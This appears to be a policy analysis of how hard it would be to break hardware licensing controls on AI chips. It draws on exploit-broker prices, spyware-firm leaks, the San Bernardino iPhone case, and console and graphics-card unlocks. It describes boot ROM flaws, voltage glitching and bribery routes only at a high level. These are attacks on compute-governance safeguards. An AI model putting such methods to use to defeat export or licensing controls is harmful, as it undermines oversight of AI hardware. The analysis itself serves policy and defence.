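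The code is voluntary. It had 21 supporters at its launch in April 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni*, and 27 by July 2026. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that without a way to hold governments to account, the code was "a mere declaration of intent". She thought governments were unlikely to volunteer for such a mechanism, since many consider these tools important to their security. Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, have not joined. An industry group's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any country that had signed.

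In November 2026 the process produced guidelines for companies. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments adopted them and that firms face no penalties for ignoring them. The Greek news site Dnews reports in *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* that 43 countries attended the conference and that, under the guidelines, contracts should forbid resale without approval. Such a clause is as hard to enforce as a promise of exclusivity, because the seller rarely learns what happened to a copy.

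Neither text fits governed chips well, because both deal with intrusion into other people's devices, and an operator who removes the limits from his own chips is not spying on anyone. Governments would probably need to extend the rules to cover him.

The several dozen states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. They added intrusion software after reports of abuse by customers of firms like Hacking Team. Tsyrklevich found that this had made little difference by mid-2015. Italy gave Hacking Team broad permission to export, the company's sales kept rising and its suppliers stayed with it. Each government decides how strictly to license exports, and it may be a customer itself or want to protect a local company. Intermediaries can also weaken a seller's own restrictions. Netragard's programme was supposedly open only to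 American buyers, but Hacking Team bought through a US company with Netragard's knowledge. For governed chips, customs officers would be more likely to stop a laboratory instrument or a shipment of processors than a file sent by email.

Governments or manufacturers could also outbid other buyers and have the flaws fixed. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities and reports them to the manufacturer, but it acknowledges that brokers pay more because they are paying for secrecy. For complete attacks on phones, the broker Crowdfense posts prices 20 to 40 times the prizes at the Initiative's hacking contests. Matching those prices would be expensive and would encourage more people to look for flaws. It might also achieve little, because if different people find the same flaw as rarely as Ablon and Bogart's data suggest, a defender's enemies will not be using most of the flaws it buys.

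The case for buying exploits is stronger with governed chips, because there are few designs and each chip is valuable. A reward of $20 million would be less than 0.5 per cent of the value of the chips smuggled to China in 2024, estimated at $5 billion to $7 billion. A reward would work best for firmware flaws, which an update can close. With a boot ROM flaw, the seller could take the reward and still sell the break to owners of existing chips.

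## What exploit prices say about the cost of finding a break

Hardly anyone publishes what it cost to break a chip, so people often estimate the cost of finding a break from exploit prices. This works tolerably for some prices and badly for others, and the most famous figures are not sale prices. The reasoning is that nobody would produce exploits at a loss, so if exploits for a device sell for X, a break of that device costs at most about X to find. If that were reliable, a regulator could judge a chip's protection from a price list.

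### From a price to a cost

A finder has to earn back his failed searches as well as the successful one. If each search costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, he needs 1/*p* searches on average, so he stays in business only if his revenue per exploit, *R*, satisfies

*c*/*p* ≤ *R*.

Suppose a search costs $200,000 and one in five succeeds (both figures are invented). A break then costs $1 million on average, although the search that found it cost only $200,000. A state that starts its own programme should budget for that average, but it may need more, because there is a 33 per cent chance that five searches all fail and an 11 per cent chance that ten do.

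Tsyrklevich reports that Hacking Team, the Italian spyware company, paid for a search of this kind. It gave the researcher Rosario Valotta €3,500 a month to run automated tests on web browsers from about May 2013 until January 2014, or roughly €28,000 in total, not counting the months its own developers spent on the results. Valotta's tools made the browsers crash many times, but Hacking Team apparently never turned a crash into a working exploit. One of the crashes came from a Firefox flaw that VUPEN used to win the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2014.

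VUPEN had people who could exploit that flaw and Hacking Team did not. An exploit's price therefore bounds the cost of finding a break only for someone with the seller's skills. A state without such people would have to recruit or train them first, which could take years no matter how much it spent.

The price of one copy can also understate what the finder earned. Toropov charged about $40,000 for a non-exclusive Flash exploit and three times as much for exclusive rights. If the higher price reflects what he expected to earn from repeated sales, he could have spent up to $120,000 finding an exploit and still broken even.

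An exploit may sell for less than it cost to find, even though nobody plans to work at a loss. Once the exploit exists, the finder has already spent the money, and if he is in difficulty he may take whatever he can get. iVerify, a phone-security company, asks whether a spyware firm that had lost its Western customers to sanctions would start selling older exploits to criminals. A thief can accept even less, because he did not pay for the development. Peter Williams, for example, accepted $1.3 million for his employer's tools, a small part of the employer's estimated loss.

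More often the price is well above the cost, because a seller without competitors can charge whatever the exploit is worth to the buyer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, the unsigned compilation, lists several offers for a single Linux exploit that the American researcher Charlie Miller described in 2007. Miller had done the same work whichever offer he took, but one US agency offered $10,000 and another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. The second agency finally paid $50,000 without that condition.

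Buyers also pay for an attack to be kept secret. The broker Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much as the Pwn2Own contest for complete attacks on phones, but only two to five times as much for an attack on a home router, according to TrendAI. The broker and the contest may have different requirements, but this can hardly explain why the gap is so much larger for phones. A likelier reason is that spies gain far more from secret access to phones than to routers.

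The buyer may also be paying for future maintenance. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that buyers pay for continued access and that outsiders overlook the upkeep. In his example, a $7 million phone exploit needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, which after three years would add up to more than the exploit cost. Jamf's *Three lessons from DarkSword* gives an idea of the work involved. DarkSword, an iPhone exploit kit whose source code leaked, had to support 26 firmware variants in each of six iOS releases, or 156 versions in all.

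An owner breaking his own AI chips would need much less of this upkeep, because there are few chip designs and he can refuse optional updates. A boot ROM exploit would need almost none. He also has the chip in front of him, whereas the most expensive phone exploits have to work remotely without the victim touching anything. But he may have to defeat a tamper-proof enclosure, which no phone has. Phone exploit prices could therefore overstate or understate the cost of finding a break in an AI chip.

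The original argument still supports a fairly modest conclusion. A completed sale of an exploit that the seller did not steal suggests that someone with the right skills expected finding such an exploit to cost less than the total revenue they would earn from it.

### Bids, asking prices, sales and bounties

Most published exploit prices do not come from completed sales. The table gives examples of each kind of price, in US dollars. A "full chain" is a set of exploits that together take over the whole device.

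| Date | Parties and target | Sum | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Toropov to Hacking Team: Flash, three non-exclusive sales | $39,000 to $45,000 each | Completed sales | Tsyrklevich |
| 2014 | Netragard to Hacking Team: Adobe Reader | $80,500, after asking $100,000 | Completed sale | Tsyrklevich |
| 2014 | COSEINC to Hacking Team: Internet Explorer | $360,000 | Asking price, no sale | Tsyrklevich |
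| 2016 | Azimuth Security to the FBI: iPhone 5c | $900,000 | Sale reported by the press | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| 2019 | Zerodium: full chain for iPhone / Android | $2 million / $2.5 million | Posted price | TrendAI |
| 2020 | Tianfu Cup, China: iPhone 11 Pro | $180,000 | Contest prize | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| 2023 | Operation Zero: full chain for iPhone or Android | Up to $20 million | Posted price | SecurityWeek |
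| 2023 | Pwn2Own: full chain for iPhone or Google Pixel | $250,000 | Contest prize | TrendAI |
| 2024 | Crowdfense: full chain for iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | Posted price | TrendAI |
| 2024 | Crowdfense: escape from a virtual machine on a server | $500,000 | Posted price | TrendAI |
| 2024 | Crowdfense: Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | Posted price | TrendAI |
| 2025 | Apple: full chain | Up to $2 million | Manufacturer's bounty | Ellis |

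A posted price doesn't by itself bound the cost of finding a break, since there may never be a sale at that price. It also serves as advertising. In September 2023 Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand, though phones had not become a hundred times harder to break. Posted prices may also be lower than what buyers pay. According to SecurityWeek, the firm's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, told TechCrunch that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed, though he had an interest in defending his own figure.

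If a buyer's posted price for a break attracts no sellers for years, finding the break may cost more than the buyer is offering. Another possible explanation is that the people who could find it have better offers or refuse to deal with that buyer.

Asking prices are negotiable. Hacking Team got a fifth off the price of the Adobe Reader exploit, and another broker cut its price from $150,000 to $95,000 for a Windows exploit that Hacking Team apparently never bought. Tsyrklevich calls COSEINC's price exorbitant. The $360,000 price of an unsold exploit is only what the seller hoped to get.

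A bounty that a manufacturer has paid can bound the finder's costs in the same way as a sale, but an advertised maximum cannot. Bounties also compete with brokers' offers. Apple's $2 million bounty is 29 to 40 per cent of what the broker Crowdfense offers for an iPhone exploit, and IntoMobile's *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door* (2026) notes that publishing a flaw leads Apple to fix it, which destroys the value of months or years of work. Some finders accept less because a bounty is legal, public and quick.

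TrendAI examined archived prices from the Nvwa Project, a Chinese buyer whose website has since closed, and found that it paid much less for flaws in firewalls and similar equipment than for flaws in the computers and phones behind them. Crowdfense's list has the same pattern. But Chinese prices are harder to interpret because Chinese researchers have fewer places to sell. The government has kept them out of Pwn2Own since 2018, and Ellis says Chinese rules require newly found vulnerabilities to be reported to a ministry within 48 hours. A price of $180,000 at the Tianfu Cup may therefore be low because the state has little competition as a buyer.

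Some Chinese agencies pay for results instead. The contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a US indictment cited by Ellis. The customer doesn't care whether the contractor used an exploit or a stolen password, so the cost of the cheapest method limits the price. An AI developer without a licence could rent computing power abroad, and would not pay more for a chip break than renting would cost.

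### What development costs when somebody records it

Records of development costs would be better evidence than prices, but they are rare. Hacking Team's emails contain one partial example. In August 2014 the company hired Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000 a year. By April 2015 he had finished an exploit that gave an attacker full control of Windows from inside a browser, and he received a bonus of about $20,000. His pay for those eight months and the bonus came to about $60,000. Digital News Asia's *Hacking Team leaks* cites Wired's estimate that the exploit could have sold for $80,000.

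The true cost was probably higher than $60,000, because Ching had a working demonstration before Hacking Team hired him and that figure leaves out the original discovery. He also needed a second flaw, which he may have bought from a contact who quoted him about $15,000. With both included, the cost could have been close to the market price or above it.

For modern phones there are only general statements about cost. Apple wrote in September 2025 that spyware firms' exploit chains "cost millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not break the figure down, and it had a reason to emphasise how expensive its phones are to attack, because it was introducing a new protection at the time. *WEN ETA JB*, by two security researchers (Benoist-Vanderbeken and Perigaud, 2019), says that a full iPhone chain had become too time-consuming for people who unlock phones as a hobby, but gives no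 figure.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

The San Bernardino case lets us compare the price of one way into an iPhone model with the cost of another. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used but could not try every passcode, because the phone slowed repeated guesses and might erase its data after ten. The bureau asked a court to make Apple write software that would remove these limits, and Apple refused. In March 2016 the FBI withdrew its request because it had found a way in without Apple's help.

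It had reportedly paid $900,000 to Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that later became part of Trenchant, Williams's employer. The figure comes from a 2021 Washington Post report, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites, not from a published contract.

In September 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, demonstrated a different method on the same model. He defeated the limit on guesses by restoring the phone's memory to an earlier state, which erased the record of failed attempts. He used inexpensive parts from ordinary electronics suppliers.

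The cost of those parts is not comparable with $900,000, because it leaves out his labour and years of experience. If the project had taken six months of a specialist's time at $200,000 a year, it would have cost about $100,000, a ninth of what the FBI paid.

However, the FBI was in a hurry because it was in the middle of a terrorism investigation and a public court case, and Skorobogatov's demonstration came six months later. It also had only one phone with the evidence on it, whereas a researcher can ruin a few test phones while he learns. Azimuth could offer a method that already worked. On these figures, the FBI paid an extra $800,000 for speed and a lower risk of failure, which may have been reasonable. It may also not have known that the cheaper method would work.

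The two methods also differ in how much they cost to use on each phone. Azimuth's was a software exploit, which would cost little to use on more phones of the same kind, while Skorobogatov's required careful physical work on each one. If that work cost $1,000 a phone, the software method would be cheaper in total for anyone with more than 800 phones, even at $900,000. A police force with one phone and a smuggler with 50,000 AI chips could therefore make opposite choices at the same prices.

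A regulator that used the known price of $900,000 to estimate how much an attacker needed to spend would have overestimated the amount about ninefold. However, the iPhone 5c was an old model without the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor. Newer phones are harder to break, which has encouraged people who propose governed chips.

### Whether the iPhone is a fair model for governed chips

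The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone as a precedent for controls on AI chips. Its paper *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that mechanisms on the phone's chip already stop people from installing unauthorised applications. It proposes a similar security module for AI chips, which would block a chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules require one, a valid operating licence. A later CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), calls the iPhone's Secure Enclave "highly reliable".

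Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up in recent years but argues that this is weak evidence about how governed chips would fare. Getting around an export control matters far more than unlocking an iPhone, so an adversary would invest much more in it. A state would extract the firmware and search it for flaws. It would also try to steal the source code, hack the engineers who wrote it and tamper with the software supply chain. Rohlf concludes that regulators should assume an adversary will find and exploit any vulnerability the chip has.

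The sums at stake support his argument. Crowdfense's whole buying programme in 2024 had a budget of $30 million. A state with 50,000 restricted AI chips worth $40,000 each has $2 billion of hardware that it cannot fully use. Even if it spent $30 million on a single break, that would add only 1.5 per cent to the cost of the chips.

More money does not always buy a break, however, because the firmware may have no usable flaw. In the earlier example, where a search costs $200,000 and succeeds one time in five, $10 million pays for 50 searches. If there is a flaw to find, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 70,000. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the firmware has no usable flaw, no amount of searching can raise the chance of success above 70 per cent. If it has none, the state would have to attack the chip physically.

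Rohlf also understates what the iPhone has withstood. Its attackers include intelligence agencies with large budgets, not just people who want to unlock their own phones. Most of those agencies attack remotely, though, whereas the owner of a governed chip can take it apart. Police who have a suspect's phone are in a position closer to the chip owner's, and the FBI got into one such phone for under $1 million.

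The iPhone may be less secure than its public record suggests. Public methods of unlocking iPhones have become rare. Benoist-Vanderbeken and Perigaud attribute this to the time it takes to develop a full exploit chain, which would suggest that the protections work. IntoMobile attributes it to researchers' incentive to sell their findings privately, in which case flaws may be as common as before. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from the public record how much each contributes.

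Two cases support IntoMobile's explanation. Schneier (2024), in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, describes an attack that secretly compromised iPhones over four years and defeated a hardware memory protection. During those years the protection would have appeared intact to anyone outside the operation. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published a boot ROM exploit for Apple's A12 and A13 chips, the first of which went on sale in 2018. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026), the attacker needs physical access to the phone and a small circuit board, and no update can remove the flaw. IntoMobile thinks companies that unlock phones for the police almost certainly had similar techniques already.

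The A12 exploit runs before Apple's signed software loads, so it undermines the guarantee, which CNAS had praised, that only legitimate firmware and operating systems can run on the device. It does not necessarily expose the secrets in the Secure Enclave, which is a separate processor. The A12 went nearly eight years without a public break, which would be a useful life for an AI chip if nobody had a private exploit during that time.

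The two sides disagree less than they seem to. CNAS says existing mechanisms need hardening because manufacturers do not usually design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It suggests starting with chips that visibly show any tampering, in places inspectors can visit, and relying on the chips alone only later. Rohlf accepts that a good design can make attacks expensive. He wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design with a different key in each chip might meet that standard, but one with a memory flaw common to all chips would not.

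CNAS and Rohlf disagree about how good the protection has to be. CNAS thinks imperfect protection can still deter tampering if tampering is expensive or risks destroying the chip, while Rohlf thinks protection must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. CNAS has the better case where inspectors can count and examine the chips. Where inspectors have no access, as with smuggled chips in China, an owner need not fear discovery, so Rohlf's standard seems right for any flaw that all the chips share.

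### Whether AI makes older prices too high

Most prices in the table date from before AI systems could do much of the work of finding flaws. If AI has since made the search cheaper, those prices overstate what a break costs today.

There is good evidence of progress in using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. Ellis reports that Google's Big Sleep system found more than 20 unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs, including one in the SQLite database that attackers were apparently preparing to use. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, along with 18 real ones nobody had known about. Expert security teams had built the three best systems, and Ellis concludes that AI helps experts more than amateurs on well-protected products.

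These results are already old for such a fast-moving field, and newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, are more capable. In *The History of iOS Exploits*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, two researchers at iVerify, warn that there is a lot of hype about what these models will do, but still expect them to change how people develop iPhone exploits.

AI can reduce the work of adapting exploits as well as finding them. TrendAI describes the contents of a hacker's workstation that became public in August 2025. The hacker, who probably worked in China's interest, relied heavily on AI services that translate code between programming languages. An attacker with a firmware exploit for one generation of AI chips could use such tools to adapt it to the next.

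None of these results involves a chip's boot ROM or physical protections, so they provide little direct evidence about the cost of breaking a governed chip. AI's effect on that cost should depend on how much of the work is reading code. Suppose two breaks each cost $5 million to find. The firmware break takes $4 million of code analysis and $1 million of laboratory work, and for the physical break the split is reversed. If AI cuts the cost of analysis by three quarters, the firmware break falls to $2 million but the physical one only to $4.25 million. AI cannot yet replace the sample chips an attacker ruins or the time needed on an ion-beam machine.

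Defenders can use AI too. Ellis expects it to help manufacturers remove whole classes of flaws, and he thinks the best-protected phones are becoming more expensive to attack. In 2024, the top posted price for an iPhone chain was ten to fourteen times the $500,000 that Zerodium normally offered in 2015. Prices from 2015 therefore probably understate the cost of attacking a current iPhone, even if AI has made a 2015 phone much cheaper to attack.

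AI chips stay in use for years, and an attacker can search a chip's boot ROM again with each better AI model that comes out. The manufacturer can fix only the boot ROM flaws it finds with the tools available before production. An exploit price from the year a chip went on sale would therefore increasingly overstate the cost of breaking it. With firmware, the manufacturer can also search again and issue fixes, which CNAS's design would force owners to install.

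### The missing price for an AI chip

The Crowdfense and Zerodium price lists, as TrendAI reproduces them, do not include a price for a break of an AI accelerator, and neither do the roughly 150 figures in *Confirmed Historical Prices*. The closest is a million-dollar offer involving the limit on cryptocurrency mining in Nvidia's consumer graphics cards. Crowdfense lists $500,000 for escaping a virtual machine, which is relevant to data centres, but that exploit defeats the software that separates customers on a shared server, not the chip's own protections.

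The absence of a price for AI chip exploits is not evidence that the chips are secure. Governments do not yet require on-chip licences, so an owner has little to gain from breaking a chip's security. Rohlf adds that even a perfect mechanism would achieve nothing if some equally powerful chips lacked it, because an adversary would use those instead. As long as equally powerful chips without the mechanism are easy to get, there may be no market for a break, whatever it costs to find.

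If a market develops, the price of a break will depend mainly on the value of the computation it unlocks. Under a licensing law, a break that made those 50,000 unlicensed chips usable could be worth up to $2 billion to their owner. A seller with no rivals could ask for $100 million even if finding the flaw had cost $1 million, so a regulator could not take the high price as proof of strong protection.

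A low price would be more informative. If several sellers had independently found working breaks and sold them for $200,000 each, the protection would clearly be weak. CNAS has suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, which would give regulators some of this evidence before they rely on those features. If researchers soon claimed a $1 million prize several times, regulators would know that the chips could not stop a smuggling network, let alone a state. An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence, because someone with a break might expect a smuggler or a government to pay more for it.

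## Unlocking markets for graphics cards, consoles and phones

Someone who unlocks a games console is in much the same position as the owner of a governed AI chip, because he already has the device and wants to remove a restriction the manufacturer put there. Spyware customers, by contrast, want to get into other people's devices unnoticed. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk in which Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the Xbox One, compared securing a console to building a shelter on hostile territory.

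In the United States, unlocking one's own device can be illegal, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress reviews the exemptions every three years (Hawking 2026, *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*). Smartphones have an exemption, but unlocking a console to play pirated games does not qualify for one.

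### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a governed chip is a limit that Nvidia placed on its own graphics cards. In 2021 people earned Ether, the Ethereum network's currency, by "mining", which meant running huge numbers of repetitive calculations on graphics cards. Miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded with a limiter, later named Lite Hash Rate (LHR), which first appeared on the RTX 3060 in February 2021. It detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, but did not slow games. Nvidia said that users could not remove the limiter because the driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another.

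Nvidia itself undid this protection within a month. In March 2021 it released a test driver for developers that lacked the limiter, and owners could install it. The checks did not block the driver because it was genuine Nvidia software. Nvidia withdrew it and introduced an updated limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that Nvidia eventually put the updated limiter on every card in the series except the RTX 3090. A governed chip could fail in the same way if its manufacturer signed a test version of the firmware and released it by mistake. An update could make chips reject the leaked version, but only if owners had to install the update.

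The limiter cut mining to about 50 per cent of full speed. In August 2021 NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, announced a workaround that raised this to 70 per cent, recovering about two fifths of the speed miners had lost.

In February 2022 a hacking group called LAPSUS$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, which confirmed the theft of employee credentials and proprietary information. AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* reports that the group published an 18.8-gigabyte archive, mostly source code. LAPSUS$ also claimed to have a complete bypass of the mining limiter, and in early March it asked $1 million for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*. The group said the bypass worked without replacing the card's firmware and advertised it as "big money for any miner developer". The bypass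 may never have existed, since TechRadar's *Hackers demanding million-dollar prize for leaked Nvidia GPU mining bypass* reports that the group gave no demonstration and that earlier claims to have cracked the limiter had turned out to be fraudulent.

In May 2022, NiceHash released a working bypass, software that restored full speed on every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. The Polish site Benchmark.pl tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 117 million calculations a second, up from 85 to 88 million. Results on other cards are less certain. A TechPowerUp reader got only 65 million from an RTX 3080, up from 55 million, though he may have set up the software wrongly.

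NiceHash had a partial workaround six months before the source code was stolen, and may well have completed this unlock without the stolen code.

The speeds also suggest roughly what LAPSUS$'s offer was worth. Miners could already reach about three quarters of full speed with existing software. If a card at full speed earned $2 a day (an invented figure), a bypass bought in early March would have added 50 cents a day, or about $32 a card by the time NiceHash's unlock came out nine weeks later. The buyer would have needed about 32,000 cards to recover the $1 million price. If there had been no partial workarounds, the bypass would have added twice as much per card, and the buyer would have needed only 16,000. Tom's Hardware thought at the time that even a large mining operation would probably not find the offer worthwhile.

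NiceHash did not need to charge for its unlock because it earned money from miners who used its service. A cloud company that broke governed chips could likewise keep the method to itself and sell cheap computing, so no one would ever see a price for the break.

Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, so the limiter lasted about 15 of the 19 months in which it mattered. Though imperfect, it cost miners a good part of their income for most of that time. For AI chips, which stay useful for years, 15 months of protection would be much less satisfactory.

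The Nvidia case is most relevant to controls that restrict one kind of work and permit others. A chip that blocked large training runs but allowed everything else would also have to detect what kind of work it was running, and its owner could vary the workload until the chip misclassified it. A licence that covers all computation avoids this problem. Nvidia also had a weaker motive to enforce its limit than a manufacturer facing legal penalties, since miners were paying customers.

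### The Nintendo Switch and Team Xecuter

The Nintendo Switch, released in March 2017, used an Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1, whose boot ROM contained a programming error. By early 2018 at least three groups had found the flaw independently. One was ReSwitched, a group of hobbyists that included the researcher Kate Temkin. Another was fail0verflow, which had already unlocked several consoles. The third was Team Xecuter, a commercial group that announced in January 2018 that it would sell a product for every Switch. Temkin had informed Nvidia and Nintendo and planned to publish later that year, but someone leaked the flaw in April, and she and fail0verflow published immediately.

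Free tools soon followed, but Team Xecuter still found customers. From mid-2018, resellers offered its accessory and software for about $50. The free projects mostly refused to support piracy, while Team Xecuter's software made it easy. According to the US Justice Department, buyers also needed a licence from Team Xecuter to unlock all the software's features. A seller can therefore still build a business on a published break if it adds something the free version lacks.

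Nintendo had sold almost 18 million Switch consoles by the end of March 2018, and no update could fix the flaw in them. The factory could burn small corrections into new chips, so consoles sold from mid-2018 no longer had the flaw, and a redesigned processor followed in 2019. These changes made unlocking harder but did not end the trade in unlocking tools. In 2020 Team Xecuter brought out modchips for the newer consoles, which are small circuit boards that disturbed the processor electrically as it started. Installing one took skilled soldering, while an early Switch could be unlocked by connecting an accessory.

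In October 2020 US prosecutors announced charges against three alleged members of Team Xecuter. Gary Bowser, a Canadian arrested in the Dominican Republic, pleaded guilty a year later, and a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison in February 2022. He also agreed to pay $4.5 million in restitution and $10 million to settle a civil case with Nintendo. But by the time prosecution removed the first seller, knowledge of how to make the group's modchip had already spread. Copies were on sale by 2021, and hobbyists later built their own version around a microcontroller that cost a few dollars.

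*The Power of Physical Access* (Trent, 2019) draws the sweeping conclusion from the Switch and earlier consoles that people with little or no funding will always defeat such protections once they have the device in hand. This is fair for the early Switch, because the flaw was a coding mistake and attackers could test ideas on a $300 console, whereas sample AI chips cost about a hundred times as much.

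In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) object that researchers often cite modchips to justify adding tamper sensors to circuit boards but rarely discuss errors in the design of the system. The early Switch supports their complaint, because a sensor on the board would not have stopped its boot ROM from accepting bad input through an ordinary port.

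For governed chips, the most worrying part of the Switch case is that consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. If researchers found a boot ROM flaw three years into a chip's production, the manufacturer could correct it in new chips, but owners of chips already sold could keep using the break. A regulator could stop accepting attestations from the older chips, but it would then also reject those of honest owners.

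### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, on sale from November 2013, went more than 12 years without a public break of its hardware. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, said that hackers had modified every earlier console to enable piracy, but had not done so with the Xbox One or Sony's PlayStation 4 in nearly six years. This overstated the PlayStation 4's security, since hackers had released ways to unlock its older firmware by 2018.

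RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the conference talk that announced the break, describes how the protection worked. Microsoft signed and encrypted each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. Only the boot ROM lay outside this scheme, so Microsoft kept it very small and added countermeasures against physical attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the boot ROM's executable code at about 19 kilobytes and mentions random delays that make it hard to time a disturbance.

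The speaker, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, defeated the boot ROM by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage twice. The first disturbance made the chip skip a protection, and the second made it run his code. He could then decrypt the firmware and load unsigned software at every level. No update can fix this, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

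The break itself is well supported. The conference abstract describes the defeat of the console's boot ROM, and TechSpot calls the demonstration the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The details are less certain because they come from other people's accounts of the talk. Semiconductor Engineering gives each disturbance a success rate of about 1 per cent, so both would succeed in about one in 10,000 attempts. *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog post by The CyberSec Guru that retells the talk, says a success takes between one and 30 minutes. At one attempt a second, 10,000 attempts would take nearly three hours, so either the console must restart several times a second or Gaasedelen must have improved the odds with better settings.

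According to the same blog, he began in early 2024 and had never done this kind of attack before. Finding the right timing took up to millions of automatic restarts, which wore out several memory chips. If he had worked full-time for two years at $200,000 a year, identifying the attack would have cost about $400,000 plus equipment. The actual cost was probably lower, because he may have worked only part-time. Applying the finished method takes a cheap microcontroller and some soldering.

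He also used AI extensively to write emulators, programs that imitate the boot ROM and the hardware around it, so he could rehearse attacks without a large collection of test consoles. If the blog is right, AI can already reduce the amount of sample hardware a physical attack uses up, as well as speed up the reading of code. He still wore out memory chips in the process.

The break covers only the original 2013 model. The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had switched on monitors for sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014, and Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) lists protection against such attacks among the features of the later Xbox One X. Gaasedelen suspects the monitors can be attacked in the same way, but he has not shown it. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the method impractical for widespread use even on the original model.

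### Bribery in place of a break

Phones can have two kinds of lock. The manufacturer restricts which software the owner can install, and hobbyists remove that restriction by jailbreaking, sometimes with a boot ROM exploit such as checkm8. A network operator may also tie a phone to its network until the customer has paid for it. The operator's staff or computers can remove this second lock, so an attacker can go through them instead of breaking the phone's security.

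Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani citizen, ran a business unlocking phones between 2012 and 2017. According to the US Justice Department, he bribed employees of the American operator AT&T to approve unlocking requests and later to install malicious software on its network. The scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million, or a little over $100 a phone. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021.

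An operating licence for AI chips would also depend on an office that approves requests. Someone who bribed an official there would receive genuine licences, which even a perfectly secure chip would accept. The sums involved would be much larger than $100 a device. But a regulator would have far fewer customers than a phone company, so it could require two officials to approve each licence and could check the number of licences issued against the number of chips it knows about.

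### What time and price can measure

Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* covers an older console. Hackers modified the Xbox 360's disc drive firmware in 2006, about a year after the console's launch. Other methods followed in 2007 and 2009, and Microsoft's updates closed nearly all of them. The longest-lasting hardware method dates from 2011.

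| Device | Time to a public break | Main reason to unlock | Price to the owner | Work on each device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cards with the mining limiter | 1 month by accident, 15 months for the full unlock | Mining income | No separate charge | Install a program |
| Nintendo Switch, early model | 13 months | Pirated games and home-made software | About $50 | Connect an accessory |
| Nintendo Switch, corrected models | About 2 years | The same | The price of a modchip, plus fitting | Skilled soldering |
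| Xbox 360 | 1 year for the disc drive, 6 for the lasting hardware method | The same | The price of a modchip, plus fitting | Soldering |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | 12 years | The same, but probably weaker | Cheap parts | Soldering |

The time to a break depends on how hard people try as well as on how good the protection is. If a break requires *E* person-years of skilled work and attackers put in *a* person-years each year, it should take about *E*/*a* years. The 12 years it took to break the Xbox One therefore don't show on their own how secure the console was. The break would have taken 120 person-years of work if ten specialists had worked on it the whole time, but only 2.4 if one specialist had spent a fifth of his time on it.

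Gaasedelen took two years, which suggests that the true figure was nearer the bottom of this range, though he could build on others' work, including Chen's public description of the design. TweakTown mentions numerous failed attempts over the decade, but few people may have tried hard. In a Hacker News discussion of the break, one commenter said that the Xbox One has hardly any exclusive games, and another said that owners can already run home-made software by registering for the official developer mode. These are only opinions, but they plausibly explain why skilled people chose other targets.

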